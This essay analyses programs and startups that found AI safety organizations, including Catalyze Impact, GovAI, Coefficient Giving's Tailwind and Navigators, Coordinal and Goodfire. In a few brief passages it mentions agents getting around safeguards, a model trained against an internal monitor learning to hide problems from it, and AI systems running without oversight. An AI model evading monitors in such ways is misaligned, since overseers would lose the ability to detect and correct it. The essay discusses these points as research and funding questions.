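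Refine partly tests this view, because its cycle was built around questioning ideas and dropping the weak ones. Five people wrote about 25 posts in ten weeks, or one each every two weeks. A funder who only counted answers would have been pleased with that pace and might have renewed the program, even though none of the participants had found what Refine was looking for. The count measured activity, and dropping ten weak ideas doesn't necessarily lead to a good one.

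After four weeks, Shimi could have sent each idea to two outside researchers without the participant's name and asked which existing approach it most resembled. If the researchers had easily named one for all five ideas, Shimi would have learned in September that the recruiting had missed its target, in time to invite a few people from other fields to criticize the work.

But such a check could also do harm. The outside researchers would judge novelty by the same assumptions that Refine was trying to escape, and an unusual idea may just look confused after four weeks. Many good ideas would fail the check, which means a low s in the staging formula. The check would also have gone against Shimi's decision not to evaluate people during the program, since constant judgment makes it harder to take risks.

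A funder can learn very little even from Refine's final result, that none of its five participants found a radically new direction. If each had a 5% chance of finding one, all five would fail 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the chance were 20%, which would be remarkably good, all five would still fail 33% of the time. At 5%, Refine would have needed about 45 participants, or nine cohorts, for a 90% chance of at least one success. Shimi's other reasons for stopping were therefore stronger than the lack of a success.

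Staging a project by the questions it must answer seems to work once there is a definite idea, because people can then list what would have to be true and test the doubtful parts first. Before that, a funder can only choose promising people and give them time, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does with established scientists. Refine gave its participants 12 weeks, and one of them was nearly new to the subject. Lean had been in development for ten years before the Lean FRO wrote its first roadmap, and by then its users could say what was missing.

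## Catalyze Impact, GovAI and Project Tailwind: programs built for AI safety founders

Refine looked for people who could invent a new approach to alignment. Several newer programs have the easier task of finding capable people and helping them start almost any kind of organization. Catalyze Impact, an incubator that ran its first program from London, introduces potential co-founders to each other. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy and trains people to work on it, employs would-be founders for a year. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers money and a list of wanted projects, but no course.

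### Catalyze Impact

Alexandra Bos began Catalyze in 2023 to create more jobs in AI safety. Existing organizations were growing too slowly to employ all the good researchers who wanted to join the field, so many worked alone or took jobs elsewhere. Independent research was a poor option for senior people with a mortgage and a family. Bos knew Charity Entrepreneurship from having applied the year before and reached roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants.

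In its first large fundraising pitch, Catalyze proposed a three-month program for a mix of up to 20 researchers and organizers, with one month online and two in London. Researchers had to bring a proposal for a research organization, which a panel of experts would assess for its path to impact, room to grow and general promise. Organizers needed about two years' experience managing projects and, ideally, a successful company or charity. Catalyze took the idea of pairing strangers through shared work from Charity Entrepreneurship. But its participants supply the ideas, as in most startup incubators, rather than receiving ideas that have already had 80 hours of research.

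The full plan would have cost $635,000, or about $32,000 per participant, mostly for housing, stipends and Catalyze's own salaries. Catalyze thought it could run a reduced version for $260,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and planned to go ahead with an adjusted program. In the meantime it had tested parts of the service on real users, much as Ries would advise. It ran a one-week design sprint with a new evaluations group, advised other young organizations, and hosted a dinner and a question session for potential founders. About 130 people expressed interest in the full program.

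The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and drew more than 200 applicants. In the first phase, participants worked together online on assignments that developed their plans and showed them whom they worked well with. The call for applicants, *AI safety incubation program applications open*, describes the second phase, held in London in January. Co-founders worked in person on the first steps of building their organization and kept testing whether they suited each other. They could also request a stipend, book office hours with mentors and meet possible funders from a seed funding network Catalyze had assembled, which offers new organizations roughly $50,000 to $300,000.

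### The eleven organizations

Catalyze introduced 11 organizations after the pilot. The table lists nine of them with their plans at the time.

| Organization | Planned work | Legal form | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Testing safeguards against AI agents that try to get around them | Probably a nonprofit | $400,000 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company | Tools and AI agents that speed up alignment research | Public-benefit corporation | $400,000 |
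| TamperSec | A box for AI servers that detects physical tampering and erases a secret key | Company | Up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Recording the brains of mice in order to build computer models of brains | Company | An investment round |
| More Light | Protecting insiders who report wrongdoing at AI companies | Nonprofit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Automating safety research with AI agents | Probably a nonprofit | $100,000 |
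| Luthien | Turning AI control research into software that companies can use | Nonprofit | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | Research tools and theories that AI adapts to each situation | Nonprofit at first | $100,000–500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Testing whether AI agents stay safe when they run for days or weeks | Probably a nonprofit | $50,000–200,000 |

The other two were Aintelope, a nonprofit that simulates brain-like mechanisms to study cooperative behavior, and AI Leadership Collective, which runs fellowships for employees of leading AI companies.

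At least seven of the 11 had only one founder at this point, even though the program was built around finding a co-founder. Two of these solo founders, Ronak Mehta of Lyra and Thibodeau, had both planned to automate safety research and soon combined their work in a nonprofit called Coordinal Research.

Some of the organizations had started without Catalyze. TamperSec's founder, Jonathan Happel, had been working on the company full-time since September 2024, with support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other programs. Catalyze may still have helped TamperSec, but it would probably have existed anyway.

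Luthien fits the program's purpose better. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, had been a machine learning engineer at Meta and Amazon and then a MATS fellow working with METR. Redwood Research had already developed the main ideas of AI control, so Luthien needed someone to turn them into working software more than it needed new theory. Dhyani told Catalyze that before the program "I had no idea how to build a company or a non-profit." Within two months of its founding, Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 through the seed funding network, and about a month later Dhyani had enough money for more than a year.

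In January 2026, Luthien joined Seldon Lab's second batch. Seldon invests in startups, so Luthien's plans had presumably become more commercial since it launched as a nonprofit. This is a good sign, because a second program with its own standards chose to back the work. But it also makes it harder to say who deserves the credit. MATS, Catalyze and Seldon can each list Luthien as a success, so adding up their lists would count it three times.

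Other founders found it harder to raise money. Wiser Human had received $15,000 from the network, about 4% of what it was seeking, although its founders said the program had also helped them prepare larger grant applications. Coordinal had raised $110,000. Catalyze chose these two and Luthien as examples of promising organizations, and its update gave no sums for the other seven. Another graduate, Cecilia Callas, reported seed funding for a project on communicating AI safety that doesn't match any of the 11 original descriptions. Callas and a co-founder may have changed their plan, which would be normal a few months after an incubator.

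### What an average gain of 11 months means

Participants estimated that the program had sped up their work as founders by about 11 months on average. That would be an excellent result for a three-month program. However, the question makes sense only for people who would have founded something similar anyway. Mehta could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze, an effect that can't be measured in months. A few large guesses can also dominate the average in such a small group. If nine people answer six months and one answers five years, the average is 11.4 months.

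Catalyze also asked participants to compare the program with how they would otherwise have spent their time. At the end of the online phase, 66% called it at least three times as valuable, and at the end of the London phase, 85% did. The increase could mean that working in person is better, or that some of the less satisfied people had left. For example, if 20 of 30 people are happy with the first phase and six of the unhappy ten drop out, the happy share rises from 67% to 83% without anyone changing their mind.

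Catalyze's earlier goals would be a more demanding test. Before running any programs, it said it wanted at least 30% of its organizations, or four in a group of 11, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. It hoped the organizations would produce at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years. It also wanted three in five participants to find a co-founder through the program and still be working with that person four months after it ended. The published update came too soon to settle the first two goals, though Luthien's $190,000 was less than a fifth of $1 million. Catalyze could now check all three goals. The co-founder goal would probably be the most informative, because the program directly tries to cause that outcome.

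### GovAI's salaried year

Venture capital firms sometimes hire an experienced founder as an entrepreneur-in-residence, paying them a salary while they look for a company to start. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), announced in July, adapts this practice for people who want to found an organization in AI governance and safety. A resident joins the staff for 12 months, typically on a salary of £70,000 to £113,500 in London or $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington, and gets about $150,000 from partner funders to develop and test an idea. GovAI offers regular sessions with senior staff, introductions to funders and possible co-founders, and help with finding a fiscal sponsor. It takes no share of the resulting organization.

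The resident can start a nonprofit, a company or a new project inside an existing organization, and can leave early if the venture is ready. GovAI will also accept a deliberate decision not to launch. Scientists in I-Corps can decide the same, but GovAI's residents have a year instead of seven weeks, and they still receive their pay if they don't launch. This removes some of the pressure that seems to have kept weak cancer drugs in development. However, a resident whose idea fails in the eleventh month has little time to find another.

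GovAI suggests several organizations that it would like to exist:

- **Proto-standards:** A group would bring experts together to write early technical standards quickly, for example on how hard it should be to get around a model's safeguards. Companies could adopt them voluntarily, and governments could use them when writing rules.
- **An "AI Bellingcat":** Like the investigative group Bellingcat, it would work from public data, using AI to look for illegal procurement networks, treaty violations or misuse of AI.
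- **Privacy audits:** An independent auditor would check what AI companies can see, keep and influence when customers use their models.
- **Secure America:** Security engineers with AI tools would work inside hospitals, water systems and similar facilities.
- **Placing experts:** A program would find people with AI expertise and place them in governments outside the United States.

Most of these are services or institutions, so a founder could test them without first solving a research problem, though the tests would have to differ. Companies might pay for privacy audits, and a resident could find out by trying to sell one. Hospitals often know what protection they need but can't afford it, so a resident who interviewed them would confirm the need for Secure America without finding anyone to pay for it. The resident could instead place two engineers in a hospital for three months, hire a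 separate team to attempt a break-in before and after, and show donors the results.

GovAI should find candidates easily. Its fellowship receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for a little over 100 places. Alumni of its programs have founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues, and Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations and training environments for AI companies. Both organizations predate the residency, so they show that GovAI attracts founders, but not that a paid year helps them.

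### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders rather than a course, in September 2026. It lists the initiatives Coefficient Giving wants, as an idea-first charity program might, and offers grants in three sizes that resemble a startup's funding rounds. According to Coefficient Giving, a pre-seed grant of $200,000 to $2 million usually pays for nine to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. A seed grant of $2 million to $20 million lets the team launch and grow over 18 to 36 months. A few organizations could get $20 million to $200 million or more.

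Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* explains the kind of initiative it wants by comparing AI with older industries. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine has regulators for clinical trials, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. Until recently AI had no similar institutions, and Coefficient Giving wants founders to build them. Founders may also propose ideas that aren't on the funder's list, and it expects the best founders to have strong opinions of their own.

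The page is aimed at what it calls "philanthropic founders," entrepreneurs who have the drive to build something from nothing but care more about solving a problem than about making a large profit. Their motivation matters because Coefficient Giving mainly funds nonprofits. A startup founder who still owns 20% of a company when it sells for $50 million receives $10 million, while the founder of an equally successful nonprofit receives a salary. Someone motivated mainly by the $10 million would choose the startup, even if the nonprofit paid well.

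Coefficient Giving doesn't expect many suitable founders to be looking for a program to apply to. Its *We want the world's top talent at the helm* predicts that many of the best candidates will come through talent scouts, direct approaches, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals. Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially staff of the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. It was already headhunting founders before Tailwind, and lukeprog described reshaping each planned project around the founder's strengths and opinions.

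A bounty is a cheap way to reach people the funder doesn't know. But if scouts are paid once the founder gets a grant, long before anyone knows whether the organization is any good, they could learn to look for people who impress Coefficient Giving. Holding back half the bounty until an outside reviewer has looked at the first year's work would give scouts a reason to care how the organization does after the grant.

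People who apply through the public form first describe their track record. The funder invites promising candidates to send a proposal, meets some of them for a short pitch, and then aims to decide quickly. Founders who do well can apply for more money within three months, for example if they have tested several ideas and one has gained traction. By then, a new nonprofit's evidence of traction might be some conversations with likely users or a small experiment. A funder that followed a $1 million grant with a $10 million one on that evidence would be relying mostly on the founders' ability.

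Tailwind has had no time to show results. Even a nine-month grant made on the first day would run until June 2027.

### Navigators: a list of problems instead of solutions

Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* is a separate program for people who need longer to find an idea. It offers to match participants' current salaries, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they research a problem and write a plan. It accepts individuals and teams of up to three. The first group will work on AI security, and the funder wants people with experience in fields such as national security, machine learning security or data centers.

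The program lists problems that need someone to take charge of them:

- stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- protecting models from tampering, such as an attack on their training data
- preventing catastrophic misuse of models that run outside the AI companies' own systems
- checking that large computations comply with laws or international agreements
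- getting useful work out of an AI system that may be compromised
- detecting and responding to an AI system that is running without oversight

This resembles Ambitious Impact's frontier problems in animal welfare, but participants get longer to look for a solution. Coefficient Giving expects most of them to need about a year. It ideally wants a plan that could grow to $10 million or more, but does not promise to fund one. Participants can also start a company, lead a new team elsewhere or take a job.

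### How the designs compare

| Program | Who supplies the idea | Length | Money | Ownership | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze's pilot | Participants | About three months | A stipend on request; $50,000–300,000 from the seed network | Founders choose a nonprofit or a company | Money raised, papers, lasting co-founder pairs |
| GovAI's residency | The resident, with suggestions from GovAI | One year | A salary and about $150,000 | GovAI takes no share | A launch, or a considered decision not to launch |
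| Project Tailwind | Coefficient Giving's list or the founder | 9–36 months for the two smaller grants | $200,000 to more than $200 million | Mostly nonprofits, some public-benefit corporations | The funder's judgment when founders ask for more |
| Navigators | Coefficient Giving names problems; participants find solutions | Six months to two years | Salary up to a cap, plus research costs | Coefficient Giving takes no share | A plan worth funding, or a useful role elsewhere |

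A researcher with a clear plan and no one to run the organization would gain most from Catalyze. An experienced policy adviser who can't afford to leave a job before knowing whether an idea works would be better off at GovAI or, if the idea addresses a security problem, in the Navigators program. A team that already knows what it wants to build needs only funding.

Some programs are now much shorter. The December 2026 post *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes preparing a two-week sprint in San Francisco for people looking for a co-founder. The organizers heard about their funding only about a week before the start. They got five signups in the first two days, three of them spam. They then emailed promising people directly and filled all 30 places. The sprint began on December 3, so it has no results yet. Two weeks is long enough for people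 to meet and try a few projects together, but probably too short for a serious disagreement to test the partnership.

### Measuring more than funders' approval

None of these programs has compared its founders with similar people who did not take part. Catalyze could do this because it turned away most of its 200 applicants. It could ask the 20 people it came closest to accepting whether they now run an organization, whether they still have the same co-founder, and who pays for the work. This would cost little, but the results from one group would be uncertain. For example, 10 of 20 participants might be running a funded organization, compared with 5 of the 20 rejected applicants. Even if the program had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favor would arise by chance about one time in ten. Catalyze would need data from several groups, or it could pool its records with other programs.

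They would also need a better measure than money raised. An organization needs funding to survive, but raising it mainly shows that funders approved of the founders and their plan, often before there was any work to judge. The seed network makes funding harder to interpret, because Catalyze introduces the founders to funders it recruited. Money from outside the network would be better evidence.

Fundraising totals are also hard to compare over time because the amount of money available changes. Raising $1 million within a year was a demanding target for a new nonprofit when Catalyze chose it as its goal. A Tailwind pre-seed grant can now provide twice that amount to a team that is still deciding what to do. If Catalyze's next organizations raise more than the first 11, the program may have improved, or funders may have more money.

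For some organizations, it is easy enough to think of a measure that funders don't control. Luthien could let an outside team plant sabotage in an AI agent's work at companies that use Luthien's software every day, and count how much of it the software catches. GovAI could check whether any company had changed its safeguards to meet a proto-standard. A group like Live Theory, which is trying to change how people do safety research, would be much harder to judge in its first two years.

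### Does AI safety undervalue founders?

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, argued in 2025 that the AI safety field undervalues founders. Kidd thinks the field respects researchers and writers more than people who start and run organizations, so some people who would make good founders become researchers or leave. Kidd wants the field to give founders more status and make it easier for them to start. Kidd has a personal stake in this, having spent years building MATS and served on Catalyze's advisory board, but has also seen many talented researchers look for jobs that did not exist.

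Kidd considered three objections, the first being that the field has too few good ideas for more founders to work on. The lists from GovAI and Coefficient Giving are evidence against this, at least for standards, audits, security and training. But naming a gap is much easier than finding a way to fill it, as the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project learned from its 15 ideas. The objection is stronger still for new approaches to alignment, which Refine's participants looked for without success. More founders would therefore help most where people already know roughly what a new organization should do.

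Critics also worry that growth would lower the average quality of the field. A lower average is not necessarily bad. Suppose a field has 10 organizations, 4 of them good, and 20 more start up, of which only 2 are good. The share of good organizations falls from 40% to 20%, but their number rises from 4 to 6. However, the 18 weak newcomers need staff. If each employs five researchers, 90 people are doing work of little value, and some might otherwise have joined one of the good organizations. Kidd's position holds only if weak organizations close quickly and their staff move on. GovAI's willingness to let a resident stop should help with this, though large three-year grants could make it harder.

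The last objection is that great founders don't need help, so programs will mostly attract people who shouldn't be founders. The startup studies are evidence against this, since accelerators boosted fundraising most for teams with an experienced founder, and even a short course changed founders' decisions. Dhyani's case is only one example, but it shows that a strong engineer can lack basic knowledge about running an organization. Still, given Baek and Hegde's results for the typical accelerator, this evidence supports a few good programs, not every new one. Some very able people may also need only an introduction to the problem and enough money to leave their jobs, and Tailwind seems to be designed for them.

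Even if Kidd is right on all three points, more respect for founders will achieve little unless someone has time to assess them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the shortage of grantmakers already holds up most of the tens of billions of dollars that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend within several years. GovAI and Tailwind both warn applicants that they may not get a reply. Tailwind may also close its form if too many people apply, and it automatically rejects submissions that its software judges to be written by AI.

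Founders and grantmakers may both be scarce. If so, a program that adds only founders will lengthen the queue for grants. A good incubator can shorten it a little, because after watching people work for three months, its staff know things about them that a grantmaker could not learn from a proposal and a short pitch. This knowledge would be more useful to funders if incubators also told them which founders they had doubts about, but incubators that want their graduates to raise money have little reason to do so.

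## Coordinal and Goodfire: two research startups compared

Coordinal Research, which came out of Catalyze's pilot, stopped work in the spring of 2026. By then Goodfire, the interpretability company, had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Both had founders who wanted to make AI safer, and both built software that carries out AI research with little human help.

### Coordinal's eighteen months

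Ronak Mehta, one of Coordinal's founders, explained in May 2026 what had gone wrong. Mehta has a doctorate in machine learning and left an engineering job after the MATS program in the fall of 2024. While applying to Catalyze, Mehta rated possible projects against weighted criteria, and automated safety research scored well. Mehta's first partnership, formed at Catalyze, ended in late January 2025, and Mehta then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau.

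They expected AI to speed up research regardless of whether people wanted it to, and they wanted safety researchers to benefit early. A researcher would ask Coordinal's system to repeat a published experiment with some change. The system would set up a computer, write the code, run the experiment and return a report, along with a record of its steps for a person to check.

The founders spent much of early 2025 applying for grants and got none from the large funders. The Long-Term Future Fund turned them down because they had applied as a for-profit, and it doesn't fund for-profits. They had since decided to become a nonprofit, but told the fund too late. They raised $10,000 on Manifund. In April, a funder who had rejected both founders' pitches at Catalyze reconsidered after an introduction at a shared office and an email that took Mehta three hours to write. Coordinal raised $125,000 on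 a SAFE, which converts into shares later, and Mehta set up a Delaware company in a day to receive the money.

That summer they taught MATS fellows to use AI coding tools, in workshops that Mehta considers mostly unsuccessful. In September they joined 5050. Mehta and Thibodeau ended their partnership in October. Mehta worked with a new co-founder, Leo, from November until late January 2026, then continued alone.

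### What 5050 offers

Fifty Years, a venture capital firm that backs young science and engineering companies, runs a program called 5050 for researchers who are starting a company or considering it. The program is closer to an incubator than an accelerator, which is what Mehta calls it, because participants don't need an idea and can keep their jobs. The fall 2025 program lasted 13 weeks, with weekly workshops, office hours with the firm's partners and a three-day camp. It took three to four hours a week, not counting participants' own work. Fifty Years charges nothing and takes no shares. It can choose to invest in a company later, so the program presumably also helps it find investments.

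The firm says 340 people have gone through 5050 and its alumni have started 78 companies. It also reports a 95% success rate in raising seed money, which presumably counts only the companies that tried. As with Catalyze, there is no comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

Mehta thought the program was very good but left discouraged about investors. The participants working on AI safety learned that they would have to give up much of their safety plan to attract serious investment, or rely on grants until they had a proven product. Mehta thinks most of the safety work investors will fund is security middleware, meaning software that sits between an AI model and the systems a business uses.

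Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* partly supports this. It describes five startups the firm would like to back:

- software for overseeing groups of AI agents
- interpretability tools that any developer can use
- data centers secure enough to keep out foreign governments
- controlled access to AI companies' models for outside researchers
- tests of how models treat people in distress

At least two of the five ideas are mainly about security, and none is a platform for automated safety research. But the second idea is close to Goodfire's business, so the firm was willing to consider more than security software. During the program, Coordinal tried to move toward the first idea by turning its own oversight tools into a product. To avoid being distracted by commercial incentives, Mehta dropped this plan after the October split.

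### A good benchmark score and a bad demo

In early 2026 Mehta made a last attempt to show that the system worked, partly by testing it on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution.

Mehta ran the full set about 17 times and single tasks another 77 times, fixing faults in the software along the way. Excluding outliers, the average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 of computing. Mehta got this improvement using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025 that was no longer new.

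By the end, the system reliably produced real results on six of the seven tasks, without exploiting flaws in the scoring. On three tasks, it scored well above the reference solution. If it scored about 1 on the other four, it must have averaged about 2.5 on those three, so a few tasks probably account for much of the rise. Mehta had also improved the system using the same seven tasks that produced the final score, so it might have done less well on a safety researcher's own question.

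The other part was an app that anyone could use. In mid-February Mehta showed it to a friend, who couldn't work out what to do. There were too many settings, and it wasn't clear how large a project to ask for. Mehta realized the product was much further from ready than it had seemed and decided to stop unless someone paid for the work.

Talks with Coefficient Giving had begun in December. Mehta now asked it for $1 million for one year, to pay for three engineers or researchers, some contractors, a part-time operations manager and $250,000 of computing. The funder declined in April, citing too little research experience. Coordinal still exists legally, and Mehta may revive it.

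### Users came too late

In its 2025 Manifund pitch, Coordinal Research planned to test its tools with researchers and make part of them fully available within three months. It also listed researchers' reluctance to trust automated research as one of the most likely causes of failure. The founders had identified a risky assumption, the first step in validated learning, but did little to test it.

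They got some early feedback from people at a conference in early 2025, who were interested but not amazed, and from a funder, who advised them to improve the interface. Mehta responded by building a full web application, with accounts, monitoring and its own cloud infrastructure. The code eventually ran to 350,000 lines, and a new user still couldn't operate the application.

Coordinal's founders could have run a much cheaper test. The company estimated that a reasonably sized research question cost about $100 to run, not counting specialized chips. For about $2,000, the founders could have asked 20 safety researchers for one question each, run the software themselves and sent back the reports. If most had asked for a second report, the founders would have had a good reason to build an app. But a better interface would not have helped if the researchers had spent longer checking the reports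 than the experiments would have taken them.

Mehta now thinks Coordinal should have worked toward results that outsiders could understand, such as the RE-Bench scores, six to ten months earlier. This would have helped with funders, but a benchmark score doesn't measure whether researchers want the tool. Mehta was also trying to be manager, research engineer and infrastructure engineer at once, which left little time to talk to users.

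### Can a small grant do harm?

Mehta suggests that a grant too small for the work may be worse than no grant, because it keeps founders trying without giving them enough to succeed. More than half of Coordinal's $125,000 went to computing and contractors. That left less than $62,500, enough to pay two people at most about $5,200 a month each for six months, which is very little in the San Francisco Bay Area.

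The harm is mainly the loss of the work the founders would otherwise have done. In a hypothetical case, a $50,000 grant supports a founder for a year, and that founder could have done research worth $200,000 elsewhere. The project needs much more money to produce anything. If it gets that money, it is worth $1.5 million after its remaining costs.

| Chance that the rest of the money arrives | Expected gain | Cost of the grant and the founder's year | Result |
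|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150,000 | $250,000 | −$100,000 |
| 30% | $450,000 | $250,000 | +$200,000 |

The small grant does harm in the first case and good in the second. It is more likely to do good if it pays for a test whose results could lead a larger funder to support the work or the founder to stop.

Coordinal had enough money for such a test. The RE-Bench work cost $30,000, less than a quarter of the $125,000 it raised on the SAFE, and Mehta regrets being too frugal to do it sooner. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than Mehta's. The SAFE money was too little to build an organization, but enough to find out whether the system could do research and whether anyone wanted it.

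Mehta's other complaint, about waiting, is harder to answer. Grant decisions took about six months, with no contact in the meantime, while Mehta was spending $5,000 of savings a month. One wait cost $30,000, as much as the whole RE-Bench effort. Mehta thinks founders need six to 12 uninterrupted months without having to think about fundraising. A funder could offer that and still release the money in stages, if it and the founder agreed at the start on what to test by the end of that period.

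### Large labs and one large funder

Much of what Coordinal built soon became available elsewhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overtook an early version of Coordinal's system, and a tool Mehta wrote for managing several agents at once is now essentially one of Claude Code's features. Mehta concludes that AI companies will build most safety tools of this kind anyway, faster than an outsider can. The four possible failures listed in the Manifund pitch did not include being overtaken by AI companies' own tools.

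AI companies are also automating safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from a project in Anthropic's fellowship program, describes AI agents that proposed training methods and data to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the behavior they targeted. This suggests that Coordinal had picked a good problem, but also that its counterfactual impact might have been small even if it had survived.

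Founders can check for this danger before they build anything. They could list the features an AI company would want for its own engineers, assume the company will release them within a year, and ask what would be left to sell. Coordinal might have been left with knowledge of how safety researchers work, which it could have gained only by spending time with them.

Coordinal's case fits fairly well with Mehta's view that nonprofits effectively have one large funder to convince. Coordinal applied to several other funders, but only Coefficient Giving seriously discussed paying for a whole team. Five months after turning Coordinal down, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, whose smallest grants cover the $1 million Mehta had asked for. Coordinal might have had a better chance then, although the concern about research experience would have remained.

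Mehta also regrets refusing to estimate how much the work would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The figures seemed meaningless, but leaving them out may have put funders off. A commenter replied that Mehta had been right to refuse, since invented numbers are too imprecise to guide a decision. The commenter has the better argument when it comes to choosing between safety groups. Still, founders who leave out the estimate need something else to show funders, and 20 researchers' reactions to their reports would have been more useful than a made-up number or a web app.

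### Goodfire's founders and products

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire, in June 2024 according to Contrary Research. Ho is the chief executive, Balsam the chief technology officer and McGrath the chief scientist. Ho and Balsam had worked together before, and McGrath had led a research team at Google DeepMind. Work-Bench, one of the investors, had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed RippleMatch, an earlier company he co-founded.

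Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that the company raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, with Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026.

The founders were already discussing practical uses in an August 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast. Balsam said that Goodfire wanted to make interpretability accessible, and described the engineering needed to let many users adjust a model's internal features at once. Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let people steer a model this way, but steering too little did nothing and steering too much produced gibberish. In later research, Goodfire proposed that this happens because pushing in a straight line can move a model into an internal state that doesn't correspond to anything it has learned. Its newer methods instead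 follow the curved patterns in which a model arranges related ideas, such as the days of the week.

Goodfire now sells its expertise through research projects and Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on other models. The projects are for large customers and can cost more than $1 million, with Goodfire's engineers working alongside the customer's staff. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an August 2026 interview with Balsam, gives Silico's price as $1,000 per user per month, with cheaper access planned for safety researchers. The $1,000 subscription covers about five to ten experiments a week. Balsam said Goodfire was not yet making significant money from individual subscriptions.

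Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, among the company's partners. Goodfire and another partner, Prima Mente, examined a model trained on biological data and found a new class of possible signs of Alzheimer's disease.

Silico resembles the product Coordinal was trying to build, and it also runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Goodfire originally built it for its own researchers, who used it every day and noticed that their work sped up. They also wrote what they knew about good experiments into its instructions, and users told Goodfire that this was the biggest difference from general coding agents. Silico may last longer than Coordinal's tools because that knowledge is harder for an AI company to copy by accident, although Anthropic and OpenAI have their own interpretability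 researchers.

### How sales and research affect each other

At Goodfire, research helps bring in customers. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a couple of its first large customers found the company through the 2024 interview. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in 2026 while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches. Altman was especially interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

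Cammarata argues that the insides of AI models are much less tangled than researchers had believed. For example, a neuron in an older image model responded to both cars and cats, which seemed unrelated, but Cammarata found that it was detecting a V shape common to both. An October 2026 article in Newsroom America quotes several skeptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Altman's interest shows that the research is valuable to Goodfire's business, but it doesn't show whether Cammarata or the skeptics are right.

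Customers also affect the research. Goodfire says that working on real models gives it empirical feedback. This is plausible, because a method that works only on toy examples will disappoint a paying customer. Some of this work clearly bears on safety, such as predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before it is trained. But Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* also promises customers more capable models, and biology projects may do a lot of good without reducing severe risks from AI. Goodfire can reasonably reply that methods developed on a biology model often help with other models.

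A harder question is whether to use interpretability during training. Goodfire did this to halve one language model's hallucinations (confident false statements). But a model trained against an internal monitor might learn to keep the problem in a form the monitor can't detect, leaving researchers without a reliable way to check for it. Balsam said that results so far were mixed and the subject badly understudied, but saw no plausible route to alignment that avoids shaping training. Goodfire has a commercial reason to favor this approach, since customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

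Goodfire's valuation adds to the pressure to sell widely. If the company were valued at ten times its revenue, it would need $1.25 billion in annual revenue for its value to grow tenfold, to $12.5 billion. That is about 104,000 Silico subscriptions or 1,250 projects at $1 million each, far more than safety researchers and a few leading AI companies could buy.

OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, four times its February valuation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal, which might mean more valuable to the world or to its shareholders.

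Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI instead. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names it as one of four outside groups that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement gives Goodfire a chance to test its methods on some of the most capable models, but also a reason to be tactful about a customer that could buy much more from it.

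### What one failure and one success can show

| | Coordinal | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' experience | Machine learning and independent safety research | An earlier startup, and leading research at Google DeepMind |
| Founding team | Two splits after it began | All three founders still there after two years |
| Money raised | About $135,000 | At least $200 million |
| Product | Automated safety research, never widely used | Research projects and Silico |
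| Early users | Few, and late | Large customers within two years |

When people choose one company because it failed and another because it succeeded, any difference between them can look like a cause, so one row of the table doesn't establish why their outcomes differed. Suppose 80 startups show their product to users late and eight succeed, while 20 show it early and two succeed. The success rate is 10% in both groups, yet comparing a late failure with an early success would make early contact seem to matter.

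The differences between the two startups are also hard to separate. Goodfire's founders probably raised money more easily because of their track records, and the money let them hire researchers, whose work then attracted customers. Even perfect customer interviews might not have saved Coordinal, and Goodfire might have survived a year of poor ones. The trials of scientific methods for founders are much better evidence of how much a founder's methods matter, even though few of the firms in them did research.

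The two cases can still disprove some sweeping claims. Goodfire shows that investors will sometimes pay for fundamental research related to safety. Coordinal shows that a strong engineer can complete good programs (MATS, Catalyze and 5050) and still leave the startup's most important assumption untested. But Mehta's explanation is one founder's view in hindsight, and most of what is known about Goodfire comes from the company and its investors.

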